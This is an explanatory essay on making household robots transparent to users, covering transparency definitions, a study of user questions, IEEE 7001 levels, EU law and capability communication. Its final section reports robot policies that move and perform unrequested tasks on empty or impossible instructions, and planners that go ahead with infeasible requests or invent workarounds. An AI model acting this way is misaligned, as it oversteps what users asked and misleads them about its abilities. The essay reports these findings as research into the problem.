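# Explaining a robot's capabilities, goals and sensing to its user, and the limits set by decision speed

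## What does it mean for a user to be able to inspect a robot?

A robot is transparent when the people concerned with it can inspect its state and decisions. These people include the developers who fix it, the officials who certify it, accident investigators, and end users. End users, the people who use the robot or live with it, often have no training in robotics and no access to its software.

In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) proposed that end users should be able to request accurate interpretations of a robot's capabilities, goals, progress towards those goals, sensory inputs and reliability, as well as reports of any unexpected events. All of this information should be understandable to a person.

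The wording is fairly careful, since "accurate" excludes reassuring but inaccurate accounts and "interpretations" excludes raw sensor readings. It is less clear whether the robot should report an unexpected event unprompted or only when asked. The list also omits the robot's reasons for its actions. Theodorou and colleagues do discuss seeing why a robot picks an action, but in a passage about developers debugging.

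The definition also says that an account people can understand has to give up detail, because a robot's decisions "may easily occur far faster than humans can discriminate between stimuli". This point is missing from the definition in *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2016), a workshop paper from the year before, although that paper has the same six items and the same demand for a readable format, and mentions that a robot may make many decisions per second.

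Suppose a household robot has to move 20 dishes from the dinner table to the dishwasher. One part of its software, the slow layer, chooses a step 8 times a second: reach for the blue bowl, keep carrying it, let go. Another part, the fast layer, sends motion commands to the arms and hands 200 times a second. The owner, watching from the sofa, might want any of the six items:

- whether the robot can handle wine glasses at all (capabilities)
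- whether it means to clear the whole table or only the plates (goals)
- how many of the 20 dishes are in the rack (progress)
- whether its camera has picked up the tumbler behind the jug (sensory inputs)
- how often it gets a bowl like this one into the rack unbroken (reliability)
- that a fork has just slipped out of its hand (unexpected events)

### Where the definition came from

The Bath definition was a response to a much weaker demand, in the fourth of five rules for those who design, sell and use robots. People from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences drafted the rules in September 2010 at a retreat held by two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The rules went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published them in *Principles of robotics*. Under the fourth rule,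 designers must not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users; instead "their machine nature should be transparent".

The drafters were concerned about robot toys and companions, where a lonely owner might grow attached to a robot and the manufacturer might then announce that it has needs or desires that cost money. They had in mind a right to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the robot really is and perhaps what its maker built it to do. They suggested a visible bar-code, or a public register that lists each robot's functions. They admitted that this rule was the hardest to phrase.

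Bryson helped write both the rule and the 2017 definition, so the criticism in the later paper is partly self-criticism. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a manual on a website would satisfy the rule. Some users won't manage to find, read and understand that manual. Even a perfect register entry for the dishes robot would describe a machine for clearing tables, but it wouldn't tell an owner why the arm has stopped in mid-air with a bowl in it.

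Other researchers had used "transparency" to mean informing users while the machine runs. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) used it for telling users how prone a system is to error in a given context, and Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds (2006) for alerting users when a robot behaves abnormally. Theodorou and colleagues include both ideas, as the fifth and sixth items of their list, but think them too narrow because both deal only with exceptional circumstances.

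Users have reason to want access to a robot's ordinary decisions too, because an alarm for abnormal behaviour works only if the robot's software detects the abnormality, which isn't guaranteed. Theodorou and colleagues compare relying on such an alarm to replacing one black box with another. They concede that the alarm is still worth having, since software that models its surroundings can often register that a sensor reading is very unlikely without diagnosing the cause. Users also need to know what normal behaviour looks like to recognise a departure from it. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (Wortham and Theodorou, 2017) cites Kim and Hinds's hospital study, in which staff sometimes mistook a robot's correct behaviour for an error.

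Theodorou and colleagues also argue that artificial intelligence never needs to be mysterious to us in the way that evolved minds are, because people write it. This is convincing for a robot that follows a plan somebody wrote, but much less so for one whose behaviour comes from training, because its makers chose the data and the training method but did not write the rules.

There is also a case against full openness. Wortham and Theodorou, two of the definition's three authors, suggest that a companion robot may comfort people partly because they credit it with a mind of its own, so exposing the mechanism could make it a worse companion. They present this only as a hypothesis, and it hardly applies to a robot that loads dishwashers. Privacy is a more relevant concern for that robot. If it can report what its cameras pick up in a kitchen, that information must be retrievable, and a thief or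 a company that wants to profile the household could retrieve it too.

Usage has not settled since 2017. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, say that every step from sensory input to final decision should be observable. In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025), transparency means that the robot communicates its intentions, uncertainties and unexpected events, which is about what a worker standing next to a cutting robot needs. The six-item list falls between the two. It covers ordinary operation but leaves room to omit most of a modern robot's many intermediate steps.

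### How a robot decides

Robot software runs in a loop. It reads the cameras, joint sensors and touch sensors, computes an output and moves the motors, and the next readings reflect whatever changed. A software layer's control rate is the number of new outputs it produces per second, in hertz (Hz). A decision event occurs each time the software selects or changes an action, a step or a motion command.

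Robot controllers vary widely in how they turn sensor readings into outputs. Sado and colleagues distinguish deliberative control, in which the software keeps a model of the world and plans ahead, from reactive control, in which it responds to each stimulus with one action at a time and needs no such model. Hybrid controllers do some of both.

The Bath group worked with reactive plans, which are ranked sets of goals and actions, each triggered by sensor conditions that the software rechecks continually. In the version Wortham and Theodorou describe, the plan starts from a few "drives". Each drive has a priority and a releaser, which is the sensor condition that switches it on. Once a drive is on, the planner works down through sub-plans to a single action.

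For the dishes robot, the top drive might be "avoid people", released when a hand comes near the arm. Below it might be "recharge", released by a low battery, and then "clear the table", released as long as the camera finds dishes. If a child reaches across for a biscuit, the top drive takes over on the next pass through the plan and the arm stops, even if nobody foresaw that situation. The robot resumes clearing a few passes after the hand has gone.

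Such a plan is easy to inspect, at least in principle, because a person wrote and named every element, and the planner can report each one as it runs. This is how the Bath group's display, ABOD3, can highlight plan elements live. But Theodorou and colleagues say there may be thousands of calls to plan elements per minute, which they consider too many for a system whose only output is speech.

Many newer robots have no such plan. They run a learned policy, a model trained to choose actions from what the robot senses, without hand-written rules. Some policies learn from human demonstrations and others from rewards. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers build one by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further on robot movements (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards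 Agentic Robots*). The resulting model may have no internal part that corresponds to "clear the table", so there may be no named element to highlight.

The controller is split into slow and fast layers because large models interpret scenes better than small ones but run more slowly. *Helix*, in which the Californian robot maker Figure announced a humanoid controller, describes a slow layer with 7 billion parameters that interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a fast layer with 80 million parameters that outputs wrist, finger, torso and head targets 200 times a second. The invented dishes robot uses these rates. Its chore is also realistic. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the next version, which adds a third layer for balance that runs 1,000 times a second, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, in 61 actions and without human help.

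What the layers pass to each other matters as much for inspection as their speed. In Helix it is a single latent vector, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning in words. Hi Robot, another system that Qin and colleagues survey, passes down a short verbal subtask about once a second. An owner who asks Hi Robot for its current goal could be shown that subtask. With Helix, someone first has to build a translator for the vector and show that the translation is right. According to Qin and colleagues, latent vectors carry more information but are opaque to monitoring, while text, paths and waypoints can be checked but express less. Some systems instead use readable program code for the top layer, often written by a language model, and leave the delicate contact work to a learned policy.

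In one minute, the dishes robot's slow layer makes 480 choices and its fast layer sends 12,000 motion commands, 25 for every choice. Most of the 480 choices will just confirm the one before, such as to keep carrying the bowl. So "what is it doing?" has several correct answers at any moment, such as clearing the table, carrying a bowl, or turning its left wrist by a degree or so, and someone has to choose which level of detail to report.

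Theodorou and colleagues justify the loss of detail in their 2017 definition by the speed of a robot's decisions, but the volume of information is also a reason for it. Playing a recording back slowly would deal with the speed but would not reduce the amount of information. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, give the example of a household robot that fetches drinks. Even if it could explain all of its actions properly, the details would greatly exceed what its user could take in. Theodorou and colleagues suggest offering different levels of abstraction, with a completion bar for one person and the full plan for another.

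### What the user does with the answers

People inspect a robot mainly to predict what it will do. They base these predictions on a mental model, which is their idea of how the robot works. Everybody who deals with a robot forms one, with or without help. Wortham and Theodorou think that people without technical knowledge tend to start from science fiction or assume that the robot has motives like their own. An owner who does this sees the dishes robot pause and concludes that it is thinking or is fed up, when its camera has lost the bowl against a white tablecloth. Sado and colleagues warn that poor mental models can make the whole interaction fail.

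Wortham and Theodorou consider a mental model's accuracy unimportant as long as it predicts the robot's behaviour. An owner who believes that the robot "goes for the big things first" may be quite wrong about the neural network and still know to move the vase. But this is a weaker requirement than the "accurate interpretations" of the 2017 definition. A simple but inaccurate model may predict the robot's behaviour every evening until the lens is greasy, and then fail when the owner needs it.

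People's predictions of what a robot will do in turn govern how much they rely on it. Their trust is calibrated when they rely on the robot as much as its performance in that situation warrants. Ergonomics researchers have studied this idea since the 1980s, as *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) recounts. They usually find that too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse.

Theodorou and colleagues illustrate both with a robot that provides health care to elderly people. A patient who fears the robot refuses to use it and may not get treatment in time, unless a human overseer notices. A patient who trusts it completely keeps using it after it has broken down, because nothing has revealed the fault.

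With today's household robots, it isn't sensible for an owner to trust the robot with every task or with none. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots, running a later controller called Helix 2.5, completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. At that rate, an owner who always walked away would return to an unfinished job 44 times out of 100, while one who never used the robot would do 56 jobs by hand that it could have done. The average is little help in predicting whether a particular robot will finish a particular task, so the user needs an account of what this robot can do on this task.

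The aim is therefore for users to trust a robot the right amount, rather than simply to trust it more. A 2011 review by Peter Hancock and colleagues claimed that people cannot benefit effectively from robots they do not trust. Wortham and Theodorou disagree. They argue that people happily deal every day with others they only half trust, and follow advice from computers they know to be fallible.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends correcting overtrust by revealing the conditions under which a robot may fail, and undertrust by demonstrating what it can do. It also proposes structured first sessions in which new owners encounter the robot's limits before using it unsupervised. For the dishes robot, a session might use chipped mugs and a wine glass the owner doesn't mind losing. The paper cautions that the way a designer presents the robot's statements of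 confidence changes how people use them. Even a correct figure can therefore leave an owner trusting the robot with dishes it can't handle reliably.

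## What should a user be able to ask?

Three researchers proposed the six items in the 2017 definition. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) asked 100 members of the public what a user should be able to ask. Many of the participants' questions fit the six items, but others, such as what the robot would do if something went wrong, fit them badly or not at all.

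### A hundred people and 1,893 questions

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and showed them household robots in 22 scenes. Fifteen were video clips, averaging about 35 seconds, cut from public demonstrations by robot makers and laboratories. In one clip, two robots put groceries into a fridge. In another, two robots wipe up a spill and fill a dishwasher. The other seven were written reports like those a robot might leave for an owner who has been at work. They mostly list completed chores, with a few mishaps such as a broken plate.

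Each participant got four or five clips and two reports, in random order. After each scene, they wrote two questions about what the robot had done and two more that a robot like it should be able to answer in general. They also rated how important it was to them that a robot could answer each question, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The instructions ruled out general questions, such as ones about the weather. Participants wrote 2,037 questions. The researchers discarded 144, mostly commands phrased as questions ("Could you clean the fridge?"), which left 1,893.

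Wachowiak sorted these questions without fixing any categories in advance, merging similar ones until 12 categories and 70 subcategories remained. As a check, a second person sorted 96 of the questions again, eight from each category, and chose the same category for 79% of them. Two people picking among 12 categories at random would agree about 8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible: (0.79 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or 0.77. That is fairly good for questions as ambiguous as "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks", which may be about the robot's abilities or about the forks. But the check covered only a twentieth of the questions, and the second person used categories Wachowiak had already drawn up.

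| Category | Share | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you wash the dishes for me too? |
| Performance | 10.7% | How easy did you find closing the cupboard? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | What items do we have to make a meal? |
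| Time | 6.5% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? |
| How it knew | 6.4% | How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? |
| Mental states | 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? |
| How it decided | 5.4% | How did you pick the lunchbox items? |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Will you dry the dishes after washing them? |
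| Technical details | 2.7% | How do you see the objects around you? |

Research on explainable robots mostly deals with why-questions, but these make up only a tenth of the dataset. Questions about execution details and the state of the surroundings together account for 29.5%, and a robot could answer most of them from a good record of what happened, without giving reasons. For example, an owner who has already left home might want to ask, "Did you power off the washing machine?"

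Ranking the questions by importance gives a different order. Wachowiak and colleagues estimated each category's average rating with a statistical model that adjusts for generous raters and for scenes that prompt unusually high ratings. Questions about potential issues rated highest, at 4.01 out of 5, followed by questions about how the robot knew something, at about 3.95. Why-questions (3.58) and questions about mental states (3.53) rated lowest.

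The gap of 0.43 points between potential issues and why-questions is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007, corrected for multiple comparisons). But it is smaller than the differences between participants in how important they tended to find everything, which typically varied by 0.58 points in either direction. No category averaged below 3.5, so on the whole participants thought a robot should be able to answer whatever they had asked.

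"Potential issues" also covers more than its name suggests. Of its 118 questions, 77 are what-ifs and 37 are about how the robot makes sure it does the job correctly, for example how it detects mistakes while folding. The category's 4.01 covers both kinds.

The low rating for mental states may be a relief to designers, because it is hard to know how a robot should answer when asked whether it enjoyed washing the dishes. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute survey in which 61% of people thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable. But the largest group of questions in this category is about the robot's understanding, such as which tasks it counts as part of cleaning a room. The owner of the dishes robot could use such a question to check, before it starts, whether it takes "clear the table" to include a half-finished jigsaw.

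### Who asks what, and after seeing what

Novices asked for simple facts more often. Of the 100 participants, 76 were novices, who rated their experience with robots between 1 and 3 on a 7-point scale. Execution details made up 23.3% of the novices' questions, compared with 15.7% among the 24 more experienced participants, and the surroundings made up 9.8%, compared with 3.1%. The experienced group asked more about potential issues (by 4.6 percentage points) and about how the robot had decided (by 3.5 points). Perhaps people who have dealt with robots have a better idea of what to worry about.

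Wachowiak and colleagues report no significance test for these differences, and 24 people is a small group. "Experienced" is also relative, because only four of the 100 had ever programmed a robot and only 33 had interacted with one.

How people learned about the robot's work made a bigger difference to what they asked. Questions about execution details made up 36% of the total after written reports and 16% after videos, presumably because a line such as "I cleaned the dishes" leaves out nearly all of those details. Videos prompted more questions about the robot's abilities and mental states. Wachowiak and colleagues compare reading a report to coming home to a finished job, and watching a video to working alongside the robot.

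Even if the dishes robot reduces thousands of decisions to a short evening report, its owner may ask about anything the report omits. The robot can answer truthfully only if its software kept the information, so a short report doesn't reduce how much the robot has to record.

### What the study cannot show

Participants in this study watched a robot they didn't own for half a minute, with none of their belongings at risk, and had to write four questions whether they were curious or not. The robots in the clips mostly succeeded. Wachowiak and colleagues would like to add videos of robots making errors or breaking social norms. They also expect that as people get used to a robot, their questions will shift from what it can do to why it has departed from its routine. The participants mostly came from Western and English-speaking countries, and nobody recorded which answers would have satisfied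 them.

The ratings are also limited because participants rated only the questions they had written themselves. The 4.01 for potential issues therefore reflects only the people who had thought of one, not all 100 participants. The statistical model corrects for people who rate everything highly, but not for these missing ratings. A study that asked everyone to rate the same list of questions would better test what users want most.

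### The IEEE standard and its levels

IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard that sets out which questions a robot ought to answer. IEEE, a large professional body for engineers, approved it in December 2021, published it in March 2022, and lists it as active and free to read (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft. Its 13 authors include Theodorou and Wortham, who also worked on the 2017 definition.

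The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from an autonomous system, or its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction meaningful to that person. The draft defines explainability, the part of transparency that serves non-experts, as how far they can access the system's internal state and decision-making.

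The draft's definition uses the phrase "level of abstraction", which allows some detail to be left out, as the 2017 definition did, but it does not mention the speed of decisions. Its words "or from its designers" allow a written manual to count, as the British robotics rule did, but in the IEEE standard a manual is only the first step.

IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* names five groups of stakeholders: users, the wider public, certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Each group has its own scale. For the dishes robot, a dinner guest should be able to tell that it is a robot and where its sensors are. A certifier would want evidence of how the maker tested it. After an accident, an investigator would want something like an aircraft's flight recorder. At the higher levels of the investigators' scale, it would also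 log the reasons for the robot's main decisions. An expert witness might want the maker's ethical risk assessment.

The scales are independent, and a system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A robot with excellent logs for investigators could therefore comply while giving its owner no information. Winfield and colleagues warn that saying only that a system complies would be misleading.

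For users, the scale has these levels, with the dishes robot as an invented example of each:

- Level 0 is little or no transparency. The robot stops and the owner guesses why.
- Level 1 is accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation. A manual explains that the arm stops whenever a hand comes near it.
- Level 2 is interactive training material. The owner puts a wine glass on a simulated table and watches how the robot would pick it up.
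- Level 3 is a brief and immediate explanation of the robot's most recent activity. The owner presses a button and hears that the robot put the bowl back because the rack was full.
- Level 4 is a brief and immediate explanation of what the robot does in a given situation. The owner wants to know what would happen if the cat jumped onto the table, and the robot replies that it would hold still until the cat had gone.
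- Level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. The robot describes most of its steps in the first week, and by the second month mentions only the glassware.

This wording comes from *Mind The Gap*, by Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), who took it from the August 2021 draft and found no significant changes relevant to their work in the published version. The table in Winfield and colleagues' paper, a shorter version for robots only, mostly agrees. Level 1 is a user manual and level 2 is an interactive visualisation or simulation. The table is more specific about the next two levels, requiring a "why did you just do that?" function at level 3 and a "what would you do if…?" function at level 4, but it leaves level 5 undefined.

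The difference at level 3 matters because "I put the bowl back" is arguably a brief explanation of recent activity, but it does not answer "why?". According to the table, the user levels are not cumulative, so a designer may provide level 2 without level 1, or presumably what-if answers without why-answers.

Decision speed makes Level 3 difficult. Suppose the owner takes one second to notice something odd and press the button. By then, the slow layer of the dishes robot has made another eight choices, and the fast layer has sent 200 more motion commands. Strictly, the robot's most recent action is a tiny wrist movement that the owner never noticed. A useful explanation has to go back to whatever the owner saw, and the standard leaves the designer to work out how.

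*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), which predates the standard, proposed a "Why did you do that?" button for robots that help people live at home. It also suggested letting users put hypothetical questions to the internal simulation that some robots run. According to the paper, the button should be fairly easy to build for a system with a fixed set of responses but could be challenging for one that learns its ethics.

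Winfield and colleagues apply the scales to two invented products. The first, a robot teddy bear with a chatbot, reaches levels 1 and 2 for users through an online visual guide and a manual for parents, which covers risks such as a child's addiction to the toy or belief that the toy cares. Levels 1 and 2 are also enough for the second, a hospital vacuum cleaner, because it has few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds. This is sensible for a vacuum cleaner, but neither assessment requires the robot itself to answer its user's questions about what it does. The standard defines what each level involves and leaves the choice of level to a risk assessment for each product.

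Designers also have doubts. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who build automated systems and interviewed 22 of them about levels 1 to 3. Only four of the 22 found the level they discussed appropriate without conditions, while half accepted it with conditions. One interviewee asked of level 3, "but which granularity do you go for?", and the same question applies to any robot with several software layers. In the survey, 10 of the 40 thought they were likely to provide level 3, and 14 thought they were likely to provide level 4. The interviews used scenarios about video moderation and credit scoring, so they are only indirect evidence of what robot makers would think.

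Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, object that the standard gives little detail about explanations. It does not require information on how well a system works, how confident it is, or whether its explanations match its actual reasoning. Their scoresheet adds these, along with questions about the future ("will you?") and about contrasts ("why this and not that?"). In Wachowiak and colleagues' dataset, 28% of why-questions contain an explicit contrast, such as why the robot picked an orange and not some other fruit.

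The most serious omission for a user is how well a system works, because reliability is one of the six items and questions about performance make up a tenth of the dataset. A robot could reach level 4 without indicating to its owner how often it breaks a glass.

### What European law requires

A robot maker doesn't have to follow an IEEE standard unless a contract or a law requires it. Two European Union laws require makers of some robots to give people certain information.

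The first is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, whose Annex III sets mandatory health and safety requirements for machines on the EU market. The annex's passage on ergonomics, reproduced by the compliance website Certifico, includes a clause on machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the maker must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately, in words or through gestures, facial expressions or movement. The machine must also communicate its planned actions, such as "what it is going to do and why", in a way its operators can understand.

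The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*, from FEES, a federation of ergonomics societies, notes that a few articles, including those on penalties, apply earlier.

The Machinery Regulation requires a robot to communicate what it is about to do, and the example in the clause adds the reason, whereas at IEEE level 3 a robot explains what it has just done. A robot in a canteen kitchen might announce that it will move the knives first because someone is reaching across the counter, which is more useful to that person than an explanation afterwards. The clause does not specify which level of planning the robot must communicate. The slow layer of the dishes robot "plans" only an eighth of a second ahead, which is too short to warn anyone, so a maker would have to report a longer-term goal.

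It is unclear how many household robots the clause will cover. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, insofar as they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner for the home is presumably such an appliance. A humanoid that loads the dishwasher, folds towels and makes beds is harder to classify, and the regulation does not define "household appliance". The same model might have to communicate its plans to staff in a hotel laundry but not to a family at home.

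The term "self-evolving" is also open to interpretation. Reading it to cover any behaviour that comes from machine learning seems closer to the clause's purpose, because a narrower reading would exclude many of the robots that are hardest to predict. But many robots run a fixed version of a learned policy between software updates, so a maker could argue that they do not evolve in the customer's home.

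The second law is the EU's AI Act of 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), but the dates for many individual duties changed.

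Under Article 50, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that this duty was not postponed. Like the British rule that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, it requires little. The owner of a robot with cameras for eyes hardly needs the information. Some owners would rather know whether a person is steering the robot remotely, which this part of Article 50 does not cover.

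The AI Act's heavier duties, which apply to high-risk systems, include keeping logs, arranging human oversight, and supplying instructions that describe the system's capabilities, limitations and accuracy. AI that acts as a safety component of a machine, such as software that stops the arm when it detects a child's hand, could have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that the Omnibus resolved this overlap by moving machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of products, so most of the high-risk rules no longer apply to it directly.

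The high-risk requirements are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add them to Annex III of that regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for high-risk AI in products that remain in the original section, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education.

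Even then, a household might not get much information. The AI Act's instructions are for "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Unless the Commission changes this when it transfers the rules, a hotel will be entitled to accuracy figures that a family may not receive.

### "Why?" and "what if?"

The IEEE scale and the Machinery Regulation both allow for "why" questions, as does most research on explainable robots. "What if" questions have weaker support, since they appear at IEEE level 4, which designers can skip, and none of the European duties above gives users a right to an answer. Yet participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' study rated questions about potential issues highest and why-questions almost lowest.

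The users' ranking makes sense for anyone who has to decide whether to leave a robot alone. Before going out, the owner of the dishes robot needs the answer to a hypothetical question, such as what the robot will do if a wine glass slips. An explanation of why the glass slipped may help next time, but it comes too late for this decision.

"Why" came first because a why-question is usually about something that happened, so a log of the event can help to answer it. A what-if question is about a situation the robot isn't in, and answering it means predicting what the controller would do there. A person could in principle trace the answer by hand for a reactive plan. For a learned policy, someone would have to test or simulate the situation, and the simulated cat may not behave like the real one. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered both functions beyond the state of the art in robotics,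 but placed the what-if function higher.

But users do care about reasons. They asked more why-questions than questions about potential issues, and rated them 3.58 out of 5 on average. That average covers both idle curiosity, such as why a robot flipped a waffle, and complaints, such as why it threw away the milk without asking. The robots in the videos mostly succeeded, so there was little to complain about. People whose own robot has just broken something might well rate why-questions much higher.

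The two kinds of question also overlap in purpose. One participant wanted to know why the robot had put the tools where it did "so next time I can find them". This is a why-question, but its purpose is prediction, so stating only the cause might not be enough. The study is therefore better evidence for adding what-if answers than for dropping why-answers. If a robot can give only one kind of answer before its owner goes out, it should give the what-if answer.

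The table below matches the six items to the questions people asked, the IEEE levels for users and the European duties. The matches are approximate because several categories relate to more than one item. The 2028 duties apply only to AI classed as high-risk. The last two rows fall outside the six items.

| Item | Question categories | IEEE user level | European duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Abilities (12.6%) | 1 and 2; 4 for a particular situation | Written description for deployers, due by August 2028 |
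| Goals | Future actions (4.3%); how it decided (5.4%) | 3, in part | Communicate planned actions to operators, from 20 January 2027 |
| Progress | Parts of execution details (21.4%), performance (10.7%) and time (6.5%) | 3, in part; 5 | None specific |
| Sensory inputs | Surroundings (8.1%); how it knew (6.4%) | None specific | None specific |
| Reliability | Performance (10.7%); part of potential issues (6.1%) | None specific | Accuracy information for deployers, due by August 2028 |
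| Unexpected events | Parts of execution details (21.4%) and why-questions (9.8%) | 3, if the user asks; 5 | Report serious incidents to authorities, due by August 2028 |
| Reasons | Why (9.8%) | 3 | Reasons for planned actions, to operators, from 20 January 2027 |
| Hypothetical situations | Potential issues (6.1%) | 4 | None specific |

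## How can a robot say what it can do and what it is trying to do?

Questions about a robot's abilities, such as "Can you wash the dishes for me too?", are the second-largest category in Wachowiak and colleagues' dataset. The easiest way to answer them is from a list of skills written by the robot's maker. For a robot that runs a reactive plan, the list can be exact, because the robot can do nothing that isn't in the plan.

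### Why a list of skills is not enough

A vision-language-action model accepts any string of words as an instruction. Its maker can list the tasks in the training data, but the model may succeed at unlisted tasks and fail at listed ones in an unfamiliar kitchen. More seriously, nothing in the model checks an instruction against the list before the arm moves.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six of these models in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. They gave each model an empty instruction in 200 scenes. Every model moved the arm in every scene, and five of the six completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of scenes. Two of the models also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither ever kept the arm still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73%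 of scenes.

The cause is the training data, which pair every instruction with a demonstrated action. Some developers also remove the moments when the robot stands still, so the data contain no examples of declining a request. If asked to polish the silver, the dishes robot might start loading forks into the dishwasher. An owner who took this movement to mean that the robot can polish silver would be wrong.

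Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to add the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. This did not stop any of the six models from moving, and one model's success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.

A gate that checks whether the instruction affects the robot's movement did better. Before the arm moves, the software computes the opening movement twice, once with the user's instruction and once with an empty one. If the two are nearly the same, the robot stays still. This worked for five of the six models on inputs such as "xxx". With the sixth, the gate blocked 22% of valid instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" inputs.

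The researchers also retrained one model, in three separate runs, on examples that paired empty or meaningless instructions with holding still. The model stopped completing tasks when given such instructions, though the arm often drifted in two of the runs. But it didn't learn to recognize instructions it couldn't carry out. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, the retrained model still started every time, and it completed some task in 66% to 70% of scenes.

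### Checking each request

A robot can judge each request against what its camera shows instead of relying on a list of what it can do. This check suits the slow layer. *RationalVLA* (2025) describes such a system, in which a language model identifies defective or out-of-scope instructions and a separate low-level policy moves the robot.

General-purpose models are poor at this check unless told to make it. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested six models that can act as robot planners on 6,069 instructions, each paired with a photograph. The models should have declined or asked for clarification every time. One group of instructions required an ability the robot lacked. For example, a robot with only a camera and a gripper cannot answer "Does the orange smell bad?"

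The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, held back on 16.5%. On average, the models held back 41.3% of the time when the instruction named an object missing from the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when it could refer to several objects. If told to put "the glass" away when there are four on the table, a robot with such a planner would probably just pick one. More reasoning effort made the GPT 5.4 models hold back less often, perhaps because they had more opportunity to invent workarounds. In 188 cases, GPT 5.4 proposed squeezing or lifting an object to learn something the robot had no sensor for.

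Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on when to decline, with some examples, to the planner's prompt. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, this raised the refusal rate of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 93.6%. However, a planner that refused everything would score 100% on this benchmark. A household robot also has to accept the requests it can carry out, and these figures don't measure how many of those the prompted planner would refuse.

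A yes-or-no check is crude because a robot may manage a task only some of the time, and an owner might prefer a calibrated probability of success. But unlike a list of capabilities, the check takes account of the actual table and request.

### Showing a limit by moving

Sometimes a robot discovers a limit only halfway through a task. Suppose a robot doing the dishes grips a cast-iron casserole and can't lift it. If it stops without explanation, the owner may think its battery has run out or that it is waiting for permission.

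Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements that show both what the robot was trying to do and why it can't. The software needs two positions: the point where the hand got stuck (x_f) and the point it should have reached (x_d). It then looks for an arm movement that leaves the hand at x_f while other parts of the body imitate the movement the hand could not make. In the version that worked best, the software minimises this sum, plus a term that keeps the motion smooth:

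Σ d(displacement of body part b, x_d − x_f), summed over the elbow, shoulder and base

The distance d is low when a body part moves far in the direction the hand should have gone. For the casserole, x_d is directly above x_f, so the elbow rises while the hand stays on the handle. The robot makes this movement quickly, returns at a moderate speed and repeats it twice.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements, and the other half saw the robot only return to the point of failure several times. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% picked the right goal out of four, compared with 60% of the other group. They also ranked the true cause of the failure higher among five candidates, with an average rank of 1.98, compared with 3.02.

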